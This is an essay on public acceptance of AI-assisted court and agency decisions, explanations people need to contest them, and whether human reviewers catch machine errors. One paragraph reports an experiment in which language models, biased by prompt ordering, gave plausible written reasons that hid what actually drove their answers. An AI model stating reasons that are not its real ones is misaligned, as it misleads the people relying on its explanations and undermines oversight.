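Most courts and agencies that use AI keep a human in charge, at least officially. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested that arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 participants. They judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept final authority. According to Hermstrüwer's seminar abstract on the same research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), the human's review was sometimes thorough and sometimes brief.

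Participants again rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human. Giving a human the final say removed the gap overall, even when the human's scrutiny was minimal. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that this risks "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a badly flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

An officer at the benefits agency handling Joan Petrie's claim could spend twenty minutes checking the draft refusal against her file, or twenty seconds. If claimants find both checks equally fair, the agency will be tempted to choose the shorter one, since it wins the same acceptance with a sixtieth of the staff time.

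People may have had good reasons for not minding a brief review. They might assume that even a quick look would catch a gross mistake, or care mainly that a particular person is responsible for the decision. Some may also not have noticed that the review was brief, as real claimants who skim their letters might not. In the 2022 experiments, roughly one participant in five misremembered whether John had had a hearing, and the length of a review is easier to miss.

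A smaller experiment found a similar result. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 264 people to rate a legal decision described as made by a human, an AI, or a human working with AI. Participants rated the AI judge lower on the fairness of the procedure and of the personal treatment, but rated the human working with AI much like the human alone. If the groups were equal, each had only 88 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the human alone and the human working with AI.

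*Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) gives the best reason to doubt that people will accept a decision as fair just because a human signed it. Its 1,800 participants all read about a human judge deciding on bail or a sentence. The average fairness score was 3.44 out of 5 when the judge relied on expertise alone, 3.35 when the judge combined expertise with an AI tool, and 3.21 when the judge relied entirely on the tool.

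Those small differences probably understate the reaction, because the fairness score combined one question about the judge in the story with three about judges in general, and a single story is unlikely to change what someone thinks of judges in general. Participants also chose words to describe what they had read, and Fine and colleagues scored each positive word as plus one and each negative word as minus one. The average score was 7.20 for the judge who relied on expertise alone, 5.59 for the judge who combined expertise with AI, and 1.41 for the judge who relied entirely on AI.

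The two results can both be true, because a judge who reviews a recommendation briefly might still reject it, whereas a judge who relies on it entirely won't. People seem to be satisfied with very little human judgment, but they object when told there was none. Petrie's agency probably wouldn't tell her, and she couldn't tell from the refusal, because the officer's signature looks the same whether the officer read the file or signed forty drafts that hour.

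### Not everyone is reassured

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues report that giving a human the final say closed the fairness gap completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. Hermstrüwer also reports that Black participants rated the mixed human and AI courts as less fair than White participants did. In an earlier abstract, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), based on about 4,800 observations, Langenbach emphasised that the gap was smaller among Black participants than among White ones.

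These findings could all be true. If people have less confidence in human judges, they may see less difference between a judge and a machine, and adding a judge may reassure them less. But the study's emphasis changed as it grew, and Black liberals are a narrow group to draw conclusions about, so the finding needs to be replicated before a court relies on it.

Fine and colleagues' detailed results only weakly support their abstract's claim that Black participants had greater trust in AI-assisted decisions and thought them fairer. Black participants gave judges slightly higher fairness scores overall (3.39, compared with 3.32 among White and 3.30 among Hispanic participants). But race didn't significantly change the effect of using AI, except in a pattern that also depended on whether the decision concerned bail or sentencing.

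Black participants' trust in AI was more closely tied to how much they thought judges trusted it. This is only a correlation, but if judges' confidence spreads to the public, a judge who praises a bad tool could do some harm. A court that looked only at average approval could also miss distrust in a group with more reason to be wary.

### A reason can count for more than a signature

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested the effect of written reasons on 4,250 people in Germany. Each participant read three refusal letters: to an asylum seeker who wanted to move to a centre nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student who had applied to a master's programme. The letters carried either an official's signature or a notice that the decision was fully automated.

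Some letters gave no reason. Others mentioned only "applicable regulations" or described the general criteria. The most informative letters gave either the fact that had decided the applicant's own case or a change that would have produced a different result. In the daycare case, for example, the mother learned that the centres she had chosen were full, or that she might have got a place if she had considered centres further away.

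Participants rated human decisions as fairer in every version. The gap was more than 0.47 points out of 7 when the letter gave no reason or only a general one, but only 0.17 to 0.21 points when the reason was specific to the applicant. Specific reasons also improved the ratings of human decisions, though by less. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, an automated refusal that gave the deciding fact scored about 0.6 points higher than a human refusal that gave no reason. An agency that worries about how people will receive its automated letters should probably improve the reasons in them before it adds a human signature.

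In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by contrast, interpretability helped humans and algorithms about equally. The results probably differ because Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia told participants only that somebody could trace how the decision was made, while Henning and Langenbach gave them the reason for it.

Participants could not check whether the daycare centres were really full, so a false reason might have scored just as well. Some reasons that gave almost no information also scored well. When an official refused the student, saying that the decision followed the regulations did about as much for perceived fairness as explaining what was wrong with the application.

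### Why the results vary

Outside the courts, people don't always prefer a human decision-maker. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the research, describes some studies in which people found algorithms fairer, some in which they found humans fairer and some that found no difference. People tended to favour humans for tasks that seemed to need human skills, because they thought algorithms lacked intuition and subjective judgment. *Algorithms in the court* also describes mixed results in general, but reports that in recent studies of judging, people trust human judges more, or at least distrust a fully automated process.

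The kind of task doesn't fully explain whether people see a machine's judgment as fair, though. In a 2020 study of university admissions by Marcinkowski and colleagues, participants thought algorithms were fairer than humans. Henning and Langenbach's participants thought humans were fairer at admissions when the letter gave no specific reason, and saw almost no difference when it did. In the daycare case, specific reasons narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

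In the first John Smith experiment, the gap was 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence. This order fits the idea that people most want a human for moral decisions, but the differences between the gaps could be due to chance. The experiment was also too small to rule out a real difference of that size.

How fair a machine seems probably also depends on which human decision-maker people compare it with. In a policing experiment covered by the 2021 review, the perceived fairness of automated and human decisions depended on how well people's social group was represented. Someone who expects a prejudiced officer may welcome a machine, while someone who imagines a patient, experienced judge will see replacing that judge as a loss. This might explain why Langenbach found a smaller gap among Black participants.

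People can prefer a machine's judgment when a decision goes against them. In the six experiments in *For me or against me?*, with 2,794 participants, people whose own interests suffered from an organisation's decision thought AI was fairer than a human and reacted less negatively to it, partly because AI seemed unemotional. Reminding them that AI can be biased reduced the difference.

This seems to contradict *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, where John always lost and participants still thought the human was fairer. But John was a stranger to them. A manager who turns you down for a promotion may simply dislike you, and you might be relieved to hear that a program made the decision. People may expect more impartiality from a judge, so there is less to gain from replacing one with a program. An experiment would have to vary both the setting and whose case it was to show which matters more.

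The John Smith stories and the German letters can't show how winners feel, because nobody in them won. This isn't a serious gap for a court, because most contested cases have a loser, and the court needs the loser to accept the result.

### People with something at stake

The larger problem is that the participants in these court and agency experiments had nothing at stake. They read about an invented person for a few minutes and then gave a numerical rating. A real defendant who has just been detained has a strong motive to look for faults in the procedure, and the use of a computer is an obvious thing to complain about. Or he might be too worried about his family's income to care whether a person or a computer decided. The experiments can't show which reaction is more common.

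Some evidence comes from real litigants, but it concerns human decision-makers. In the American arbitration study that MacCoun describes, the procedure mattered more to litigants than the size of the award, so its importance isn't limited to studies that use invented cases. British Columbia's tribunal survey is less useful because it left out everyone who received a final decision in a contested case.

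The AI Arbitrator may eventually provide more direct evidence, but it needs both sides' consent, so its customers will mostly be people who already didn't mind the idea of AI. Their reactions will be a poor guide to how Petrie would feel about a system she never chose.

Robodebt's victims had no choice about paying. Some couldn't disprove the debt and others had the money taken from them, so their payments don't show that they accepted the debts as fair.

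A tribunal that already uses AI drafts could run a more useful test. It could tell a random half of losing parties how long the human reviewer spent on their case, then ask all losing parties how fairly the tribunal treated them. If both halves gave the same answers even when the review took twenty seconds, the finding about minimal scrutiny would be much better supported.

### Acceptance doesn't show that a safeguard works

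Suppose two agencies each use AI to draft 1,000 refusals, and 50 of the drafts at each agency are wrong. Officers at one agency read the files and catch 40 of the mistakes, while officers at the other glance at the drafts and catch two. If claimants find both procedures equally fair, a satisfaction survey won't show that the first agency wrongly refused 10 people and the second 48.

The same reasoning applies to a single claimant. Evidence favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. If 70% of people accept a refusal after a thorough review and 70% accept one after a token review, we can't infer from Petrie's acceptance which review she had. In reality the percentages might differ somewhat, particularly if people found out how little the officer had done, but agencies control most of what claimants know about the review.

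Brief reviews may still be useful, and people may be reasonable to accept them. An agency can find out how many mistakes human reviewers catch only by checking decisions against the evidence. A system can also get low ratings without being bad, since participants distrusted an algorithm they had been told was highly accurate.

Courts and agencies need people to accept their decisions, whether or not that acceptance reflects accuracy. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia warn that if people think robot judges are unfair, they may be less inclined to follow the law, so the money saved on judges could be lost to non-compliance. Enforcing an order to pay a $500 debt, for example, might cost more than $500. Henning and Langenbach add that officials who expect public distrust may never adopt an automated system, even one that would make better decisions.

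These are good reasons to measure acceptance, though its link to compliance is uncertain. The court experiments recorded ratings but didn't test whether anyone obeyed an order, and the causal evidence from policing is weak.

Compliance is also valuable mainly when the decision is right. If an officer's signature persuades Petrie that someone has considered her case properly, she may accept the refusal and never send in the payslip. The agency would record one fewer complaint, but she would go without a benefit she was entitled to.

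## What must an explanation contain for a person to challenge a decision?

Joan Petrie will send in her payslip only if the refusal letter gives her reason to think it matters. She has no such reason if the agency tells her only, "You do not meet the conditions for this benefit." If it adds, "Your employer's records show 22 hours of work a week in March," she can see the mistake, because she knows she worked 12. The sentence about her hours is probably the most useful one the agency could send her, even though it reveals nothing about the software.

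Other mistakes call for other information. Someone challenging a decision may need to attack any of five things:

| What may be wrong | How it could happen to Petrie | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded facts | The payroll record counts holiday pay as hours worked | Each fact used, its source and the dates it covers |
| The rule | The agency applies a 15-hour limit when the law says 16 | The text of the rule |
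| Its application | The agency divides a month's hours by the wrong number of weeks | The calculation, step by step |
| The software's validity | The program gives 85% to a group in which only half are over the limit | Test results for claims like hers |
| The decider's authority | An officer signs the refusal without opening the file | Who decided, under what power, and what they read |

Petrie could check the facts, the rule and the arithmetic herself. She can't check whether the software is valid, because that depends on what happened to many other claimants. She also can't check what the officer read, because only the agency knows that.

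### The smallest change that would change the answer

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a person's details that would have changed the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it for automated decisions in 2017. A computer finds the smallest change by searching for the set of details closest to the person's own that gets a different result. Someone has to decide what "close" means, since there is no natural way to compare a year of work experience with €1,000 of income.

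The method takes little work, doesn't reveal the formula, and produces sentences that anyone can understand. Wachter and her co-authors thought it would help people contest decisions and get better ones next time.

Suppose a city pays a housing allowance to tenants with a monthly income of up to €1,200. A tenant applies and gets this reply: "You would have qualified if your income had been €150 lower." That is correct for the income the program recorded, which was €1,350. But he earned only €1,150. The other €200 was his employer's refund for train tickets, which the rules don't count as income.

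The reply gives him a target but not the recorded figure, its source or the rule on refunds. If he takes it as advice and works fewer hours, he will give up €150 a month in wages to get an allowance he was already owed. If he knew the limit was €1,200, he could find the error by adding €150 and noticing that he never earned €1,350. A reply that said "Recorded income: €1,350. Limit: €1,200" would have been shorter, and he could have worked out the €150 difference from it.

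Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual that mentioned the ratio might alert the applicant to the error, but the bank's program may not choose that one. They recommend asking applicants to confirm their records, which is much simpler. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator already includes a similar step, in which the parties correct its summaries.

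### Many true explanations, and who picks one

A refusal usually has many counterfactuals. The tenant might also have qualified with another child or a higher rent. Huang and Grote give the example of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over employers' use of personality tests. It would have helped him to be told that he would have got an interview with a better personality score, while being told that he would have got one with more experience might have been equally true but useless. Even with the helpful explanation, he would still have had to show that the test was picking up his illness and that the illness didn't affect his work.

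A counterfactual meant for recourse should mention things people can change, such as their savings. Evidence of discrimination usually concerns traits they can't change, such as race or age, so one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. Checking for discrimination also takes many counterfactuals, because changing one trait at a time can miss it. For example, a program might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Even if each trait has only one alternative, *n* traits can be changed in 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 7 for three traits and 1,023 for ten.

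The organisation that made the decision normally chooses which counterfactual to send, and it has a reason to avoid embarrassing ones. Huang and Grote would instead let the person ask a limited number of questions, with help from a case worker who knows the system. Without a limit, someone might reconstruct the model or extract private information from it. They also worry that people who understand a model can game it, and that better-off people will do so more easily. Gaming is a serious concern for fraud detection, but it matters much less for Petrie's benefit, where a claimant's questions would mostly reveal the 16-hour limit.

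### An error nearby

Under Huang and Grote's definition, Petrie can't contest the refusal until somebody gives her information she can use. Freiesleben and colleagues instead define contestability by whether the decision is wrong, so the refusal is contestable even if nobody tells her anything. A claimant needs an error, a way to find it, and someone willing to correct it.

Their definitions compare the agency's decision with two better ones. The agency's decision, *d̂*(*x̃*), used an estimated model and the details on file, *x̃*. The epistemically correct decision, *d*(*x*), uses the true probability and Petrie's true details, *x*. The normatively correct decision is *y*, whether she was actually over the limit. The refusal is "epistemically contestable" if *d̂*(*x̃*) ≠ *d*(*x*), and "normatively contestable" if *d̂*(*x̃*) ≠ *y*.

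Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations can't establish either. They trained a model on German credit data and found a rejected applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344. The model would have accepted the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't help an applicant, so the model must be wrong somewhere. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the rejection was right.

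A simplified version of one of their proofs shows why. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%, and the model's estimate is double the true chance for people with low scores. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is correctly refused. A very similar applicant with a true chance of 26% gets an estimate of 52% and is wrongly approved. The refused applicant can prove that the lender approved someone almost identical, but still shouldn't get the loan.

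The argument is sound, though the credit example makes explanations look worse than they might with a decent model. The researchers deliberately let that model overfit, and it was right 68% of the time on data in which 70% of borrowers were good risks, so a lender would have been right more often by approving everyone. The argument also sets a high bar, because an explanation must be enough to overturn a decision. Huang and Grote ask only whether it is enough to get a review, and surely a decision should be reviewed if the model behind it rewards people for borrowing more.

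The problem mostly disappears where the law sets a fixed rule. "You would have qualified with fewer than 16 hours" states the rule exactly, so it can't be an artefact of a nearby error. Petrie's dispute is about whether she had fewer than 16 hours.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker, by its own standards, to change its answer. The simplest is proof that a recorded detail is wrong, together with a test showing that the model gives a different result when the detail is corrected. People would therefore need to see the details on file and be able to run the model with different ones. An agency that relied on the model to refuse a claim can hardly reply that the same model's new answer is unreliable.

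Another kind of evidence is disagreement between models that are equally accurate overall. Developers make many arbitrary choices when building a model, and different choices can lead to different decisions about the same person. Suppose an agency trains 100 such models, and 70 would refuse a person's claim while 30 would pay it. Either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong, depending on which decision is right, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person.

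This is a good reason to take a second look, but it gives only a minimum. All 100 models would refuse Petrie because they would all use the figure of 22 hours. The calculated minimum would be zero, yet every model would be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues state that the result assumes correct data. An agency that reported only how far its models agreed could give claimants false confidence.

The last kind is relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as the drafts of an essay that a student has been accused of copying. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that using more evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, but this holds in general only if the threshold is 50%. Petrie's agency, with its 80% threshold, refuses all 100 claimants with records like hers and is wrong about 15. If a new document shows that 50 of them are certainly over the limit and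 the other 50 have a 70% chance of being over it, the agency correctly refuses the first 50 and pays the rest, 35 of them wrongly. Total errors rise from 15 to 35, but nobody is wrongly refused. An 80% threshold makes sense only if a wrongful refusal is about four times as bad as a wrongful payment, and by that measure the agency has done better. Accepting new evidence is therefore still good advice, but an agency that counted only its total errors might reject it.

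Petrie's payslip could count as a correction or as new evidence, depending on how the program's input is defined. If the input is "hours worked", the figure on file is wrong and the payslip corrects it. If the input is "hours in the payroll record", the payslip is new evidence, because the agency copied the record correctly. She shouldn't have to know which applies. A right to correct "inaccurate data" would be too narrow if an official could answer that the record matches the employer's file.

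### Scores for each factor, and reasons in prose

Some tools instead score how much each factor contributed to the result. LIME, for example, makes small changes to a person's details, records how the model's answer shifts, and fits a simple weighted sum to those shifts. A chart showing that payroll hours contributed most would at least direct Petrie to the right document, though it wouldn't include the figure of 22.

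A factor can have a large effect on a score without changing the decision. Suppose job applicants need 50 points to get an interview. One scores 30 after losing 10 points because of her age, so she would have failed anyway. Another scores 48 after losing 3 points for the same reason, and would have got the interview without that loss. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested this on US census data. He counted a decision as biased if changing protected traits, such as sex or race, reversed it. Ranking decisions by the share of the score that came from those traits identified the biased ones with an AUC of 0.265, worse than guessing. Ranking them by how much the score changed when the traits were changed gave an AUC of 0.963. The second method was bound to do well because it resembles his definition of bias, but the first method's failure is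 a warning against using a trait's share of the score to judge whether it decided the outcome.

Language models can write reasons that look much more like a judge's. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) describes INACIA, a Brazilian system in which a language model sorts cases by whether they are "grounded in law" and writes reasons for its choice. But the reasons a model writes may not be what produced its answer. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. Those models are old now, but fluent writing still doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

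An agency can test the stated reasons, however, by running Petrie's file twenty times with 22 hours and twenty times with 12. If every draft is a refusal and only the reasons change, the hours cited didn't decide the case. The repeats are necessary because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

Metikoš and van Domselaar ask whether people in court need the real reasons for a decision. On one view, explanations exist to correct errors, and a false explanation will lead a litigant to challenge the wrong error. Others think the purpose of explaining is to treat people as capable of taking part in their own case. On that view, a plausible reason may be enough, since human judges don't disclose all their motives either, and people argue with the reasons judges write down.

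The comparison with judges works only if the decision depends on the written reasons. If the agency must reverse its refusal once Petrie shows that the stated reason is false, it hardly matters what happened inside the model. But if the agency can run the model again and send her a new reason for the same refusal, she could keep disproving reasons without ever getting the benefit. American courts have a similar rule, set out in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), under which they generally judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, not on better ones its lawyers supply later.

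Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that explanations should be specific to the case, true to how the system worked and understandable to people without money or expertise. They accept that this might sometimes require a simpler and less accurate model. They also cite research in which simple models predicted reoffending as well as complex ones, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Where it does exist, the choice is harder than they suggest, because a simpler model that makes 20 more mistakes in 1,000 cases is worth using only if its explanations help people correct more than 20 additional mistakes, or if being able to argue against a decision is valuable enough in itself to justify some errors.

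### What Idaho had to explain

*K.W. v. Armstrong* was about Idaho adults with developmental disabilities who received care at home or in the community through Medicaid. The state used a formula to set each person's yearly budget. In 2011 many budgets fell, and the notices gave the new amount without explaining why it was lower. When lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho asked for the formula, the state called it a trade secret.

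A federal judge stopped the state from cutting budgets without adequate notice, and an appeals court upheld that order in 2015. The next year the judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated due process. Richard Eppink, one of the ACLU's lawyers, later said the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records because of data errors before building the formula on the rest.

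Better notices would have helped someone whose form wrongly listed her as able to bathe without help, but they wouldn't have shown that the formula was bad. Showing that took the formula, the data behind it and expert witnesses, which very few claimants could obtain alone. Huang and Grote think experts should establish a model's reliability and the public should receive assurances about it. In Idaho the assurance would have come from the state, which was relying on the bad formula. Someone working for the claimants also needs to be able to check the formula.

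### A ten-euro phone contract and a trade secret

The leading European case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she couldn't be relied on to pay. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her contradicted the assessment, indicating that her credit was very good.

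An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges that determined those values. The expert also wanted her to have a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check that this information was true. The Court of Justice of the EU took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

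That suggestion is the weakest part of a good judgment. The Court held that the main purpose of the right is to let people contest decisions, and CK's best ground for contesting hers was that the company's account didn't match its result. A short list of what-ifs might have been as inaccurate as that account. But the words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely plausible, and the right of access also lets people check that the data about them are correct.

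A company can't avoid giving an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. If it thinks the explanation includes one, it must inform an authority or court, which then balances the interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). Under the EU court's ruling, Austria's general exclusion for trade secrets is also incompatible with EU law, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the judges upheld a sentence without learning how the formula worked.

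Confidential inspection is a sensible compromise for the formula, but a poor one for the claimant's own details. A regulator reading CK's file couldn't know whether her address was out of date, and a competitor would learn almost nothing from seeing it. Public agencies have less excuse for secrecy because they can require disclosure when they buy the software, though Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that suppliers may then charge more or refuse to bid.

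### Article 86 and its awkward start date

The GDPR right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it would not apply in most courts, where software assists a judge. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills much of that gap. It covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if an officer signs them. The decision must have legal effects or affect someone to a similar degree, and that person must think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), they can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

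Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, as originally scheduled. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that amendments published that July postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027. But the amendments didn't change the date for obligations they didn't specifically address, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, and Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter.

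The right applies only to "high-risk" systems, and the rules for classifying systems are in the part of the Act that was postponed. An agency could therefore argue that no system legally has that status until December 2027. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already exists. The claimant's reading seems better, since the agency's would leave the article in force for sixteen months with nothing to apply to, but courts will have to decide.

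Even then, Article 86 doesn't expressly require an agency to disclose the recorded facts, the test results or what the officer read. An agency could probably comply by sending a letter saying that a program had estimated Petrie's hours from employment records and an officer had considered the estimate. She would be better off also requesting a copy of her data under the GDPR.

### A letter Petrie could use

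The letter below covers all five possible faults. Parts of it might embarrass the agency, which is a good reason to require them, because an official who would have to write that nobody opened the claimant's letter may open it instead. The agency could test the wording by giving volunteers sample files with known errors and counting how many of the errors they find.

> Dear Ms Petrie, we have refused your claim for disability benefit for the four weeks from March 2 to March 29. The benefit is for people whose injury keeps them below 16 hours of work a week (Benefit Rules, rule 4). Pay for unused holiday does not count as hours of work. Your employer's payroll record, which we received on April 6, shows 88 hours for those four weeks, or 22 hours a week. It does not show whether any of those hours are holiday pay. You wrote on your form that you worked 12 hours a week, but we relied on the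 payroll record. A computer program estimated an 85% chance that you were over the limit, and we refuse claims above 80%. The program used your payroll hours, your type of job and your past claims, but not your form, your letter or any payslip. With 12 payroll hours a week instead of 22, the estimate would have been 6% and we would not have refused your claim. Last year we checked 200 refusals like yours against payslips and found that 30 were wrong, most often because an employer had recorded holiday pay as hours. Daniel Reid, a benefits officer, made this decision under rule 11. He read the payroll record and the program's estimate, but did not open your letter. If you think any of this is wrong, you have until May 20 to tell us by phone, in writing or at any of our offices. A payslip for March is enough for a different officer to look at your claim again. If you can't get one, we will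 ask your employer for it. You can also ask for a copy of your file, or ask what the program's estimate would have been with different details.

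## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

Daniel Reid, the officer who signed Joan Petrie's refusal, never opened her letter. An officer who read every file would probably correct some mistaken refusals like hers, but would also sometimes overrule the program when it was right. Whether human review makes decisions more accurate depends on how often each happens.

Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors and wrongly reverses a share *f* of the sound outputs. The error rate after review is:

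*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This adds the errors the reviewer missed to the errors the reviewer introduced. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 claims with *e* = 10%, *d* = 30% and *f* = 5%. Of the 100 wrong refusals, the reviewer corrects 30 and misses 70. The reviewer also reverses 45 of the 900 sound refusals. That makes 115 errors, or 11.5%, so the agency would have made fewer errors without the reviewer. Even a 5% rate of wrong reversals adds more errors than the reviewer removes, because there are nine times as many sound refusals as wrong ones.

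Review reduces errors only if *ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*. In the example *ed* is 3% and (1 − *e*)*f* is 4.5%, and the reviewer would have to catch more than 45% of the program's errors to do any good. The same reviewer has very different effects on better and worse machines:

| Machine's error rate | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 3.5% | 24.5% |
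| 10% | 7% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| 2% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 6.3% |

If the machine errs in only 2% of cases, this reviewer would make things worse even if they caught every error. As machines improve, reviewers therefore need to become more reluctant to overrule them.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they may not be. Petrie's agency, with its 80% threshold, in effect treats a wrongful refusal as about four times as bad as a wrongful payment. By that measure, the 30 wrongful refusals that reviewers prevented have a weight of 120, against 45 for the 45 wrongful payments, so the review was worth having after all. An agency has to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error before it can tell whether its reviewers help.

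A reviewer who approves every machine decision corrects no errors and adds none, so *d* and *f* are both zero and the error rate stays the same. The agency still pays the reviewer's salary, and people rate the procedure as about as fair as one with a thorough review.

### Too trusting and too sceptical

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Few cited any evidence that oversight works. Green concluded from the research that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, because they follow bad recommendations (*d* is too low) and reject good ones (*f* is too high).

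Green cites a study of London police in which officers using live facial recognition thought its matches were right three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that oversight rules encourage this shifting of blame, since they put a junior employee between the public and the people who chose the software.

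Experiments on automation bias began in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with help from a computer that was usually right. Students with the computer noticed only 59% of the problems it failed to flag, while students without it noticed 97%. Psychologists call these misses omission errors, as distinct from commission errors, in which people follow bad advice when better evidence is available.

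Newer experiments suggest that people often err in the other direction, by rejecting correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), 9% of 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect advice from an AI system, as did 3.9% of cadets at the US military academy at West Point. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. These shares depend on how often the advice was wrong, so they don't give *d* and *f* directly. The experiment tested only commission errors, not omission errors such as an officer never noticing a missing payslip.

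A reviewer may also trust advice about some people more than advice about others. In three Dutch experiments, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants followed it no more readily when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But in the second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more inclined to follow advice that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority would do badly, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence.

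They then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and didn't find the effect. They suspect that the childcare benefits scandal, which had just broken, had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination. That is encouraging if the alertness lasts, but if it fades, an average *d* could hide a serious disparity between groups. An agency would report a *d* of 30% if its reviewers caught half of the program's errors about one group and a tenth of its errors about another group of the same size.

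### A parole experiment with a coin-toss AI

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested whether people decide better when told how biased the AI is. They asked 48 Americans, none of them experts, to grant or deny parole to invented candidates based on the COMPAS data from Florida. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers made up the recommendations so that half were right.

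Participants were right in about 60% of cases under all three arrangements. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

From these averages we can work out that, without the chart, participants overruled about 51% of the wrong recommendations (*d*) and 32% of the right ones (*f*). Their review cut the AI's error rate from 50% to 41%, but they made only 40% errors with no AI at all. If they had overruled a system that was right 90% of the time at the same rates, they would have raised its error rate from 10% to about 34%. They might well have trusted a better system more, and trained officials would probably do better than members of the public.

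The paper's main claim is that the chart made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black candidates and on white candidates was 27 percentage points when deciding alone, 17 with the AI and 11 with the chart. But participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and small samples produce large gaps by luck. When deciding alone, participants saw only four candidates from each group, so a single answer moved their accuracy for that group by 25 points. Unbiased participants who were right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of cases didn't matter, but the observed gaps are so close to what luck alone would produce that the chart may have had no effect on bias.

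### The screeners who looked past the score

The best evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a program gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records such as a family's earlier contact with the welfare and justice systems. Some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the staff sometimes saw the wrong score.

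De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the score should have been in each case and compared it with what staff did. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that the program had scored too low and around 30% of the rest. Staff seem to have picked the right calls to investigate, because when a social worker then visited, more than half of the families with scores that were too low were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

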